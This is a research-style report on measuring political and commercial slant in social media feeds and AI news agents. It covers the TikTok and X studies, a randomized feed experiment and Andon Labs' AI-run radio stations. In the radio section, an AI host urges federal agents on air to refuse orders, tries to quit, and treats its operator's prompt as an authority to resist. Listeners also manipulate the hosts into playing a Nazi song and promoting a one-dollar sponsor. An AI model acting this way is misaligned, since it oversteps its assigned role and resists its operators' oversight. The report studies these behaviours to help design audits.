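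### Cited, read or left out

All of these audits rely heavily on citations, which don't reliably show what the assistant read. A model can open ten pages and cite three, or cite a page it used only for a date. It can also answer from what it learned in training and add a link afterward. Two assistants that cite the same article may draw opposite points from it, and the memory test suggests that emphasis can change even when the sources don't.

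A log of the pages found is a big improvement, because it helps show whether the search tool or the model causes a gap in citations. Suppose an assistant cites one newspaper 50 times and another five times. If the first appeared in 100 lists of search results and the second in ten, the assistant cited each of them half the time it had the chance. The search tool caused the whole gap, and changing the model's instructions would do little to close it. If both papers had appeared in 100 lists, the model would be the likely cause.

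To detect stories that the assistant's searches never found, an auditor needs a set of stories collected independently of the assistant. For a Senate race, researchers could collect everything that 50 national and local outlets published about it each day, mark the main stories, and check which ones each assistant's answers mentioned. This would take far more work than counting links. But the same method would have shown whether the Icelandic system left out what RÚV reported or only left out its name, since the same facts may have reached the answers through other outlets.

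## What studies of social media feeds show

Audits of news assistants record what a system shows people, but not whether it changes their opinions. Researchers who study social media feeds have measured both. Some run fake accounts, and some collect the feeds of real users. Others randomly assign people to different feeds, which is the only one of these methods that can show that a feed changed anyone's opinions.

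### Fake accounts on TikTok and X

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts that pose as users and record what a system shows them. The researchers control what the accounts do, so they can give two accounts opposite politics and keep everything else nearly the same.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured partisan skew in TikTok's recommendations in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week for 27 weeks, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each account watched up to 400 videos from channels aligned with one party, then spent six days watching the videos its For You feed recommended. Three language models classified the political videos from their transcripts.

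In an audit of TikTok's algorithm during an election, Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's write-up of the project, reports that Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw attacks on theirs 5.8% of the time.

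Ibrahim and colleagues compared TikTok's recommendations with a baseline of equal treatment of the two parties. Republican videos might have been recommended more because they were more popular, so the team built 48 models of what the feeds would have looked like if likes, comments, shares and follower counts explained the recommendations. The real skew was larger than in any of the models. But the models don't rule out a difference in supply. If people had posted 2.4 times as many attacks on Democrats as on Republicans, a feed that treated every attack alike could have produced the same gap. The researchers say they cannot tell whether TikTok's design or the available content caused the asymmetry.

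The training videos also came from different kinds of channels, with the Republican ones more often run by independent creators and the Democratic ones by officeholders. TikTok may have treated the Democratic accounts as interested in politics in general and so shown them more material from both sides. Only 323 of the 567 attempted runs were good enough to keep. The Texas phones lost their connection in late July and August, so the study has little data from that state for the weeks after Joe Biden left the race.

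The method at least doesn't determine the direction of the skew, since the same team had earlier found that YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the United States.

Shortly after the 2024 election, another team used a language model to run 1,120 accounts on X. Each account had one of 14 personas based on survey data, and the model selected that persona's reaction to each post. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm amplified toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts, and the amount of amplification varied sharply with the persona's ideology.

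The researchers kept each persona's behavior fixed and changed only the account's age, gender or location. Averaged over all the personas, these changes made almost no difference, but they did affect particular personas, in different directions. ChatGPT's memory had the same kind of effect, which an average over all users would also hide.

Researchers can use sock puppets to measure how a platform treats a certain pattern of behavior, but not how common that pattern is among real people. A language model simulating how a 60-year-old conservative scrolls may also do so inaccurately.

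### Feeds from real users

Researchers can avoid inventing user behavior by asking people to donate their feeds. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, for *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). A browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds. Participants also filled in a standard survey covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). The researchers then scored the posts on the same values.

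Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values.

Epstein and colleagues attribute the result to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that annoyed them. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seems to have learned more from them than from likes, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The pattern was stronger among Democrats.

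There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. In an article for Stuff, the researchers write that X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. If it did so for everyone, people who care less about those values would get a misaligned feed even if they never replied to anything, and many of those people are probably Democrats. Comparing Democrats who reply often with those who never do would help separate the two explanations, but it wouldn't settle the matter because the groups could differ in other ways.

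Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supports the reply explanation. He told users in August 2026 that the component predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that X had given it 15 times more weight for friends' posts a month earlier, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, the study describes an earlier version of the feed.

Its finding fits older evidence. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other side, compared with a chronological feed.

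### Assigning people to feeds at random

Donated data can't show what a feed does to people, because people with different opinions get different feeds to begin with. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by randomly assigning American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Through the polling firm YouGov, they paid the users to stay on that feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They did not need X's cooperation, because any user could choose between the two feeds. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

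Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, each against a comparison group that kept its original feed. The table gives the averages at the end of the experiment.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
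|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues among a person's priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on all three questions. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Party identification and hostility toward the other party didn't change.

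Among people who switched the algorithm off, the index moved by 0.02 in the conservative direction, which is not significant. The study was large enough to detect a full reversal, which would have been −0.12, since the reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

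### A small tilt in the feed

The feeds themselves differed by only a few percentage points in political mix. A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The liberal share therefore exceeded the conservative share by 17.4 points in the chronological feeds and 15.9 points in the algorithmic ones.

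X's algorithm leaned right by a point and a half compared with the chronological feed. It leaned left by nearly 16 points compared with an even split, because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans and people mostly follow accounts on their own side.

The mix of sources changed more. Posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. An auditor who scored only left and right would miss this change, which may have affected people's opinions more than the 1.5-point change did. The experiment can't separate the two effects because everything in the feed changed at once.

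The rightward lean could have a cause other than X's owner. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative content. In another country, the same algorithm might push people left.

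### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the effect to the algorithm changing whom people followed. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. Most of the change involved conservative activists. Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on following liberal accounts.

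A person who follows an activist keeps seeing that activist's posts in any feed. The researchers found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had stayed chronological. The people who later switched the algorithm off had probably followed similar accounts since long before the study began, so they kept seeing posts from many of the same accounts.

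This is the best evidence so far that a curator can have a lasting effect. It also makes the usual baseline, the chronological feed, less reliable. If the algorithm influences whom people follow, some of its slant ends up in the chronological feed, and a study that compares the two feeds will underestimate the algorithm's effect. Epstein and colleagues' comparison may have this problem.

But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence for persistence comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand, and the chronological users were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, though people who choose the chronological setting may also differ in ways that no survey measured. The evidence on followed accounts is also thin, because the gap between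 11.7% and 8.0% comes to about ten people in a group of 286.

The table offers some further support. After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had used it all along. Three of the four columns are close together, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed differs. This pattern fits the idea that the algorithm shifts people once, fairly quickly, and that the shift lasts. A follow-up that switched people back to the chronological feed and surveyed them again after another seven weeks would test this much more directly.

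### The Meta experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. This greatly changed the political content users saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. Many people took this to mean that feed algorithms have little political influence.

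Switching the algorithm off had no effect in either the Meta or the X experiment. Both studies also found no effect on polarization. The X study's new result comes from people who switched the algorithm on, a group the Meta experiment didn't have. Almost everyone on Facebook had used the algorithm for years, so any effect it had on them had probably already happened.

X is also more political than Facebook or Instagram, and the studies took place three years apart, so switching on Facebook's algorithm for a new user in 2020 might still have had no effect. Meta's null result doesn't show whether it would have.

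Changing a feed can affect polarization, though. In a 2025 experiment that Gauthier and colleagues describe, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds, and this changed how participants felt about the other party. Unlike switching a whole feed, this design lets researchers know exactly what they changed.

### What X's code reveals

Platforms could save researchers some of this work by publishing their algorithms, and X has published a lot. The Grok-based ranker turns its predictions about a user's actions into a single score for each post:

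score = Σ_a w_a · P(a)

Here P(a) is the predicted probability of action a, such as a like or a reply, and w_a is the weight that X gives that action. According to X's documentation, which HackerNoon reproduces, the company has removed all hand-written features and most rules of thumb from the system. The model uses each user's past engagement to learn what is relevant.

The release that experts examined in January 2026 lacked the weights. X added them on August 13, along with the code that filters posts, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The article's headline says that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Suppose a user has a 4% chance of liking one post and a 0.3% chance of copying its link. If a like has a weight of 1 and a copied link has a weight of 40, the post gets 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16 points. A post with a 10% chance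 of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link gets 0.14, so it ranks lower even though the user is more than twice as likely to like it.

Neither weight refers to a political party. If people copy links to conservative posts more often, the ranker will favor those posts, but the code doesn't show whether they do. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, made this point about the January release in the institute's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. He argues that bias programmers might once have written into the code can now be in the trained model, which has learned that anger holds people's attention. He also attributes a deliberate right-wing slant to Musk, which can't be confirmed from the code.

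Published code also may not be the code that X runs. In July 2026, Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). The August release included a more modest check that lets users see whether X has restricted their posts (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). If enough users shared their results, this could reveal whether X restricts one side's accounts more often, but not whether its ranking is slanted.

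### From feeds to AI curators

The X experiment was possible because users can switch between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Chatbots have no chronological setting, so it is less clear what to compare them with. Without the chatbot, a person could get the same news from a newspaper's home page, a search engine or nowhere at all. Researchers can instead compare the chatbot's selections with the pool of items it could have chosen, or turn off one component, as the Princeton team did with ChatGPT's memory. Both comparisons measure something narrower than the curator's overall effect on people.

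If readers of an AI briefing changed their minds, the cause could be the choice of stories or the wording of the summaries. An experiment could separate these effects with three groups: one that gets the agent's briefing, one that gets the same articles in their original words, and one that gets a random selection from the pool of candidate articles.

To detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations with 80% power, such an experiment would need about 1,100 people per group, or fewer if researchers adjusted for participants' earlier views, as Gauthier and colleagues did. The 0.12 figure is only a rough guide because it comes from one platform in one summer. A morning briefing might have a smaller effect than an endless feed, or a larger one if people trust it more.

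The lasting effects of curation may be easier to study in agents than on X. On X, these effects persist partly in the list of accounts people follow and partly in their opinions, and the two are hard to separate. An agent's memory is similar to that list, but researchers could erase it for half the participants after several weeks while everyone keeps reading. If those participants' briefings return to their original mix but their opinions don't, the effect persists in the readers.

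Privacy is the main obstacle to studying chatbots the way researchers have studied feeds. Posts on X are public, and Gauthier and colleagues could collect the lists of accounts that participants followed, but a chatbot's answer usually exists only in one person's account. Browser extensions can capture the answer with that person's consent, but they miss conversations in phone apps, and people who agree to install one may not be typical.

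### Data access under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers ask the largest platforms and search engines directly for data that is already public on their services. Since October 2025, researchers can also apply for private data through the national regulator where the company has its EU base, and the regulator can require the company to provide it. This second route covers records of what individuals saw and the results of the company's own experiments, which would be far more informative than anything a sock puppet can collect.

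Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of only American voters would not qualify. Companies can ask regulators to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. EU rules on researchers' access to data cover X's ranking of posts because the Commission has designated X as a very large platform. They cover an AI news agent only if it is part of a designated service or its provider is designated separately, so a small company's agent could be badly slanted and researchers would have no right to its logs.

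## Agents observed over weeks and months

Most of the tests described so far start every session from scratch, so they can't show how an agent's choices change as its history grows. A few developers have left agents running for weeks or months and recorded what the agents did. An agent's output can drift as it rereads its own earlier work, or change because the company replaces the model. Two runs with the same instructions can also diverge by chance. An auditor needs to tell these causes apart, since clearing an agent's memory would not fix a slant that came from a new model.

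### Four radio stations

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, including a store, a cafe and several vending machines. In December 2025, it gave each of four agents an internet radio station. Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026) covers the first five months.

Each agent started with $20 and the same prompt, which told it to develop a radio personality, turn a profit and expect to broadcast forever. Nobody at Andon picked the topics. Each agent searched the web for things to talk about, bought songs, planned shows, read posts from listeners and checked its audience figures.

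| Station | Model in May 2026 | What became of its news coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude Opus 4.7 | Turned to protests in January, under an earlier Claude model |
| OpenAIR | GPT-5.5 | Seldom touched on politics |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stopped |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok 4.3 | Kept returning to UFOs |

The stations had almost no listeners until Andon publicized them in May, according to Shimabukuro (2026), so listener feedback can't explain much of what happened before then.

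### One search in January

On January 8, Claude Haiku 4.5, which then ran the station Thinking Frequencies, searched the web and found reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents had killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Protest coverage came to dominate the station. By Andon's count, its use of the word "accountability" rose from 21 times a day to 6,383.

By the next day the agent had spent the rest of its $37.50 music budget on songs that fitted the story, including Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and Pete Seeger's "Solidarity Forever." It also reinterpreted ordinary pop songs, presenting Katy Perry's "Roar" as a song about refusing to be silent. On January 22, the day before a strike in Minneapolis, it told federal agents on air that they still had time to refuse orders.

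The agent kept its activist tone after the story had passed. On March 4, after 16 hours of hosting, it announced that it was ending the show because nobody needed it, and referred its listeners to groups that campaign against immigration detention.

Nobody had told the agent to favor a cause, but several parts of its setup helped its first choice persist. An agent that has just covered a protest has a reason to search for the next one, so its candidate pool fills with similar stories. The songs it bought stayed available for later shows. It also had a history of its own broadcasts, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, which studied conversations between two copies of a small model. The copy playing a human persona became more extreme when the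 other copy built on a belief that the persona already considered important.

The agent had skewed its own candidate pool, so comparing its choices with that pool would have missed much of the slant. An auditor would need a pool that the agent hadn't shaped, such as the songs and stories that a new agent finds on the same day.

Grok's station got stuck in a similar way on UFOs, a subject with no obvious link to a political party. It kept returning to them after finding online reports about federal UFO files and the registration of a government web address. So getting stuck like this doesn't seem to require a political story or a model with political leanings.

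Andon thinks the story that started Claude's activist programming was probably arbitrary, but the direction Claude took may not have been. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* notes that before this programming began, the station had dwelt on labor unions and work-life balance, then gone through a spiritual phase. If Claude tends to favor the causes of workers and protesters whatever it reads, most Claude stations would end up on the left. If the first big story sets the direction, a station that had come across a crime blamed on an immigrant might have ended up on the right.

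### One station per model

In *We let AIs run radio stations*, a discussion thread started by Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson, a reader asked whether two separate Claudes would develop similar personalities. The experiment can't answer this because Andon ran only one Claude station. If only one Claude station in 20 would turn activist, Andon would still have had a 5% chance of seeing it happen, so seeing it once rules out little except that such turns are extremely rare. Running more Claude stations would help. If Andon had run ten and eight had turned activist, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 44% to 97%.

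The same problem affects comparisons between models. Petersson describes the project as a test of which model is best at running a radio station, and blames the failings of Grok's station on Grok 4.3. He may be right, but a single station can't show whether the model is bad at the job or just had a bad run. As the urn model illustrates, early luck can determine how a long run turns out.

The news alone didn't force an agent to become political. January was a month of large protests, and any station that followed the news would have talked about them. GPT's station could search the same web but named only about 1.3 political entities a day. We can't say, though, how much of the difference between the stations came from the models and how much from chance.

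The word counts are a poor measure of slant. A rate of 6,383 a day is more than four a minute, so much of it must come from repeated phrases. Grok's station reported clear skies and 56 degrees about every three minutes for 84 days, or roughly 40,000 times, but that repetition doesn't show an editorial interest in the weather. The share of breaks between songs that mention a topic would be more informative, because a break that used "accountability" ten times would count only once.

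Even that would measure only how often a topic came up. To measure slant, people could score a random sample of breaks from each month on a left-right scale, without knowing the date or station, and compare them with human news broadcasts from the same days. A few hundred breaks per station would probably be enough to show when the tone changed and whether it changed back.

Andon also intervened during the runs. It replaced the models, and when Claude kept trying to stop, Andon added an automatic message encouraging the agent to carry on. Claude came to treat the message as an authority to resist, so some of its later rebelliousness may have been a reaction to the message and not to the news.

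Andon could test the effect of that January search more cheaply than by running 20 stations for five months. With a saved copy of the station's memory from January 7, it could start 40 copies from the same point, let 20 find the Minneapolis story, and give the other 20 a different lead story. Two weeks might be enough, since the real station changed within a day or two. If both groups drifted toward activism, the Minneapolis story was an arbitrary trigger, but if copies within each group developed in different directions, the outcome was mostly luck.

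### After listeners arrived

Thousands of people tuned in after the public launch on May 14, and some tried to manipulate the hosts. Shimabukuro, who wrote with ChatGPT's assistance, summarizes Andon's follow-up report of July 7. Listeners talked Gemini into switching languages and once into playing a Nazi marching song, for which it apologized. Grok treated someone who had paid one dollar as a major sponsor and mentioned that person 131 times. Andon eventually paused Grok's station because its output had become so poor.

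Claude's station had the largest share of listening time, at 41%, with about 11,200 hours since the launch. Gemini's had 9,700 hours, GPT's 4,300 and Grok's 2,400. Andon observed that Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and that GPT did so less. An agent that reads its own audience statistics could treat them as approval of everything it was doing, including its choice of stories, even though these figures don't show that people liked the politics.

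Data from before and after the launch shouldn't be pooled. Before May, the stations mostly responded to their own past output and the web. Afterward, listeners also gave them instructions, so a few persistent callers could have caused a shift in June. An audit of a public agent should log who asked for what, or it will attribute some of the listeners' slant to the agent.

### Notes for the next agent

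The radio station results suggest that an agent's stored history can carry a tone into its later output. Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested something similar with thousands of short runs rather than four long ones. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that each was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarize a technical document. In half of the 3,680 sessions, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. Hall and Nguyen also varied the pay, the manager's politeness and whether poor performers faced replacement. Each model then completed a survey of political attitudes.

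The models that did the repetitive work scored higher on questioning the legitimacy of the system, by about 2% to 5% of a seven-point scale. Pay and manners made no big difference. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and labor unions, while the other two models did not.

*Does overwork make agents Marxist?* reports its largest standardized effect, Claude's, as 0.6 standard deviations. This can be consistent with the much smaller-sounding figure of 5%, because a model gives similar answers each time. If Claude's shift was about 0.3 points, its answers had a standard deviation of only about half a point. The raw shift is more useful for assessing a news curator, since readers would notice how far the agent moved, not how unusual the move was for that model.

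In a follow-up of 320 sessions, each model wrote a short note for a future instance of itself, and new agents received these notes before doing the easy version of the job. The new agents' attitudes shifted if their predecessors had done the repetitive work, even though their own work was pleasant. The notes almost always described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics.

This makes drift hard to detect by reading an agent's memory. A filter for political opinions would have passed most of these notes, yet the attitudes still shifted. Running the agent with and without its notes and comparing the results is a safer check.

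The study measured answers to a survey, so it is unknown whether the drift would affect an agent's choice of news. The study also invited reflection by asking the models to note the most important things they had "noticed, learned, or realized." A note that an agent writes to speed up its next task might contain less about how the last one went. Some of the models' writing also showed that they knew they were in a study.

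Hall and Nguyen accept that the models may be playing the frustrated worker who appears so often in their training data. That would matter little to a reader, who gets the same briefing either way. But role-playing might explain what happened at Thinking Frequencies, where the agent had been working alone around the clock before it complained about the job. Andon's experiment can't test this, because all four stations had the same working hours and only one agent is known to have tried to quit.

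The next step would be to test whether these notes affect which articles agents choose. Hagar's design would suit this well, because Hagar gave the agents short memories without instructions for using them. If an agent with a note about pointless revisions picked more union statements from the same search results, the drift would count as slant.

### Learning from results

Agents can also change because they study how their work performs. *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026) describes four teams of AI agents that spent up to four weeks promoting Free Systems, the newsletter that published Hall and Nguyen's study. Each team ran on a different company's model and had $100 a week for Instagram ads. In each team, one agent picked material from about 40 past posts and split the budget, others designed and criticized the ads, and another analyzed the results before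 the next round.

Three of the four teams were strongly drawn to the same post, a study of whether AI models help would-be autocrats. If each team had picked three of the 40 posts at random, at least three would have picked the same post only about 6% of the time. The agreement was probably not chance, and OpenAI's team explained it by saying that a visible reversal or contrast stops people scrolling. A test of each team's political opinions might not have predicted this choice, because the agents were choosing what would get attention.

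By the fourth week the teams were attracting nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first, at less than half the cost per subscriber. Meta barred eight of the ads for breaking its rules. After two weeks, Bohrnsen dropped the team running on the model Kimi because its results were so poor. Even if no agent ever changed, this kind of selection would leave a company with the editorial tastes that produce the best numbers. An auditor who examined only the remaining agents would mistake those tastes for the general preferences of AI models.

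The experiment doesn't measure political slant, and there was little room for it because the archive was all about AI and politics. But its logs are better suited to the question than the radio transcripts, because the list of posts each team could have promoted is short and known.

The technology newsletter Platformer built an editorial agent on Claude Fable 5 to imitate its editor, Casey Newton, using nearly six years of posts, his edits to a colleague's articles and the staff's private chats. According to Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?*, the agent's first column, on layoffs at Microsoft, focused on whether AI had caused them. After comparing its work with real columns, the agent summarized Newton's approach as asking "who made this decision, who pays for it," and edited its guidelines so that it would look for the strongest real opponent of each argument.

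The agent wrote these changes in framing into its own instructions, based on the newsletter's archive. A slanted archive would presumably have produced slanted guidelines. Newton accepted the finished agent's first story pitch, but about 70% of its comments on drafts missed the mark, and the agent objected to calling an angry post a "dunk." The trial was short and closely supervised, so it can't show whether the guidelines would have kept changing. A developer who saved every version of such a file could at least date each change, which is harder when an agent's habits are spread across months of transcripts.

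### When the model changes

The radio stations changed models several times, and Gemini's changes are the best documented. Gemini 3 Pro ran Backlink Broadcast for its first week and was, in Andon's view, arguably the best of the four hosts at that point. After about four days, it began describing historical disasters and following them with grimly apt songs. Andon replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, and corporate jargon gradually appeared in the broadcasts. The catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" first appeared on January 6 and was used 80 times a day by January 10 and 229 times a day by January 14.

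The catchphrase appeared 20 days after the switch to the new model, so the switch alone may not explain it. The new model may have been more prone to jargon, but use of the phrase grew from zero to 229 times a day with no further change of model. By February, almost all of the station's commentary followed one template. When the agent didn't have enough money to buy songs, it told listeners that corporate algorithms had blocked the purchases, so its commentary could sound political even without news.

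When Andon installed a new version of Grok on Grok's station, the new version picked up its predecessor's catchphrases from the stored history. If a company replaces a model to remove a slant, the new model may therefore pick up the same slant from that history.

Researchers could separate the effects of an agent's history and a model update by running the old and new models, each with the old history and with an empty one. If a slant appears with the old history under both models, it comes from the history. If it appears under the new model even with an empty history, it comes from the update. Researchers would need to run each of the four combinations several times before the company withdraws the old model.

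*Changing Tunes*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concerns model updates rather than memory. It tracked how models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more so for some topics and models. The shifts often coincided with new model versions.

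The models also hedged more over time, which might account for some of the drift. If a model starts slightly left of center, hedging more will move it toward the center, which looks like a move to the right on a left-right scale. The researchers could check this by comparing answers that hedged equally in the first and last weeks. The drift might also come from newer models knowing about newer policies, since the questions came from real regulatory changes. Users would experience the drift under either explanation, but a company that wanted to correct it would need to know which one applied.

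### Proposals for long-term monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that occasional audits are not enough for systems that change this often. They want permanent monitoring like their AI Watchman project. Besides the change on abortion prompts, that project recorded a possible increase in GPT-4.1's refusals on content about Israel in August 2025. A separate four-month project found sudden changes in how models answered questions about the 2024 presidential election, a few months before the vote.

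The main obstacle is cost. Asking five models about 300 topics each week, with 20 repeats of every prompt, produces 1.56 million answers a year in just one language. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and ask foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. They also want a future US administration to revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and have it fund a program on the information ecosystem.

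Repeated questions in fresh sessions can reveal updates, especially with a CUSUM chart, but they would have missed nearly everything that happened at the radio stations. Monitors could cover this by keeping some agents running. Suppose that an auditor maintains 20 agents with their memories intact, and each week gives them the same fixed set of candidate pools as 20 new copies with no memory. Each comparison then has its own meaning:

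- If the long-running agents lean further left on average than the new ones, their accumulated history has moved them left.
- If the long-running agents differ from each other more than the new ones do, separate runs are diverging, even if the average hasn't moved.
- If this week's new copies differ from last month's, the company has probably changed the model or its instructions.

Twenty agents are too few to detect small effects, but a change as large as the one at Thinking Frequencies would be hard to miss. The long-running agents should also search for their own news between tests, because a fixed pool of news would not show whether what they look for had drifted.

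Researchers may also need legal protection to do this. Metaxa and Engler point out that some social media companies have taken legal action to discourage public-interest research, and they expect some AI companies to do the same. They want legislators to create a safe harbor for people who audit and monitor language models. Twenty automated accounts that read the news all year could easily break a company's terms of use, even if they do only what an ordinary subscriber would.

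## Commercial slant

An AI curator can also come to favor a seller, a publisher or the company that made it. A model picks up brands' reputations from its training data, so it may prefer a famous shop to an unknown one with the same offer. The model's developer may have a licensing deal with a publisher, or sell advertising. Sellers and publishers can write pages that AI systems are likely to pick. An agent can create its own conflict of interest, as when one of Andon Labs' AI radio hosts sold a sponsorship and read it on air.

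Each of these causes needs its own test. Researchers have run good experiments on brand names, but most studies of publisher deals cover only a single point in time, and there is very little direct evidence on whether models favor their makers.

### Identical offers

Commercial slant is in one way easier to test than political slant, because two offers can be identical except for the shop's name. A left-wing and a right-wing article about a strike differ in many ways. If two shops sell the same toaster for $30 and a model picks one of them 80% of the time, whichever offer comes first, the shop's name is the cause.

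Khan and colleagues ran this test with 70 shopping platforms. They took 25 products in five categories, gave each product the same name, price and description on every platform, and asked models which listing to buy. The models' preferences among platforms were weaker than those among news outlets and depended on the product category. Best Buy won 51% of its comparisons for groceries and 97% for electronics, its specialty.

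It is debatable how much of this is slant, because the prompt asked about "overall quality and reliability" and a shop's name is evidence about how it handles returns or counterfeits. An auditor could control for this by giving both shops the same stated guarantee or by using invented names.

Brand preferences can also be fragile. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that three commercial models recommended only well-known brands when the products looked identical, but this preference disappeared once the products differed in any sign of quality. Real listings nearly always differ, so the preference might do shoppers little harm. But in Song and colleagues' live searches, models often picked a worse result if it came from a site they preferred.

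Counting how often a model recommends a brand isn't enough to show commercial slant, since the brand might come up often because it is the best. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek named their top brand or other entity in 70% to 76% of 207 responses per topic, and that these top choices were stable across runs. The top choice can also depend on the language of the question. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), global suppliers dominated the answers to English questions, but the same model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language.

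### What instructions and position change

Khan and colleagues' second shopping test used real offers from Amazon sellers in France, Germany and the United States. The offers differed in price, delivery time and ratings. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time with no particular instructions and 70% when told to focus on price. When told to focus on speed, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. As in the news experiments, giving a model a goal changed its choices much more than telling it to ignore its preferences.

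In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store where AI agents chose among eight products shown in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. Their published coefficients imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one about 37% of the time and the bottom-right one about 4% of the time. Without a position effect, it would choose each one 12.5% of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't significantly reduce the effect.

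Other models preferred other columns, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller could therefore gain or lose many sales overnight without making a deal or changing its product. An auditor who doesn't shuffle the listings could easily mistake this position effect for favoritism.

### Pages written for AI

Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite a product's description using data on competitors' sales. One round of edits significantly increased the product's market share in 25% of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

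Publishers can test their own pages by randomly assigning different versions with the same facts. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), agents with search tools cited a page about 2.7 times per answer when it was plain prose and 3.1 times when it was structured. Total citations per answer didn't detectably change.

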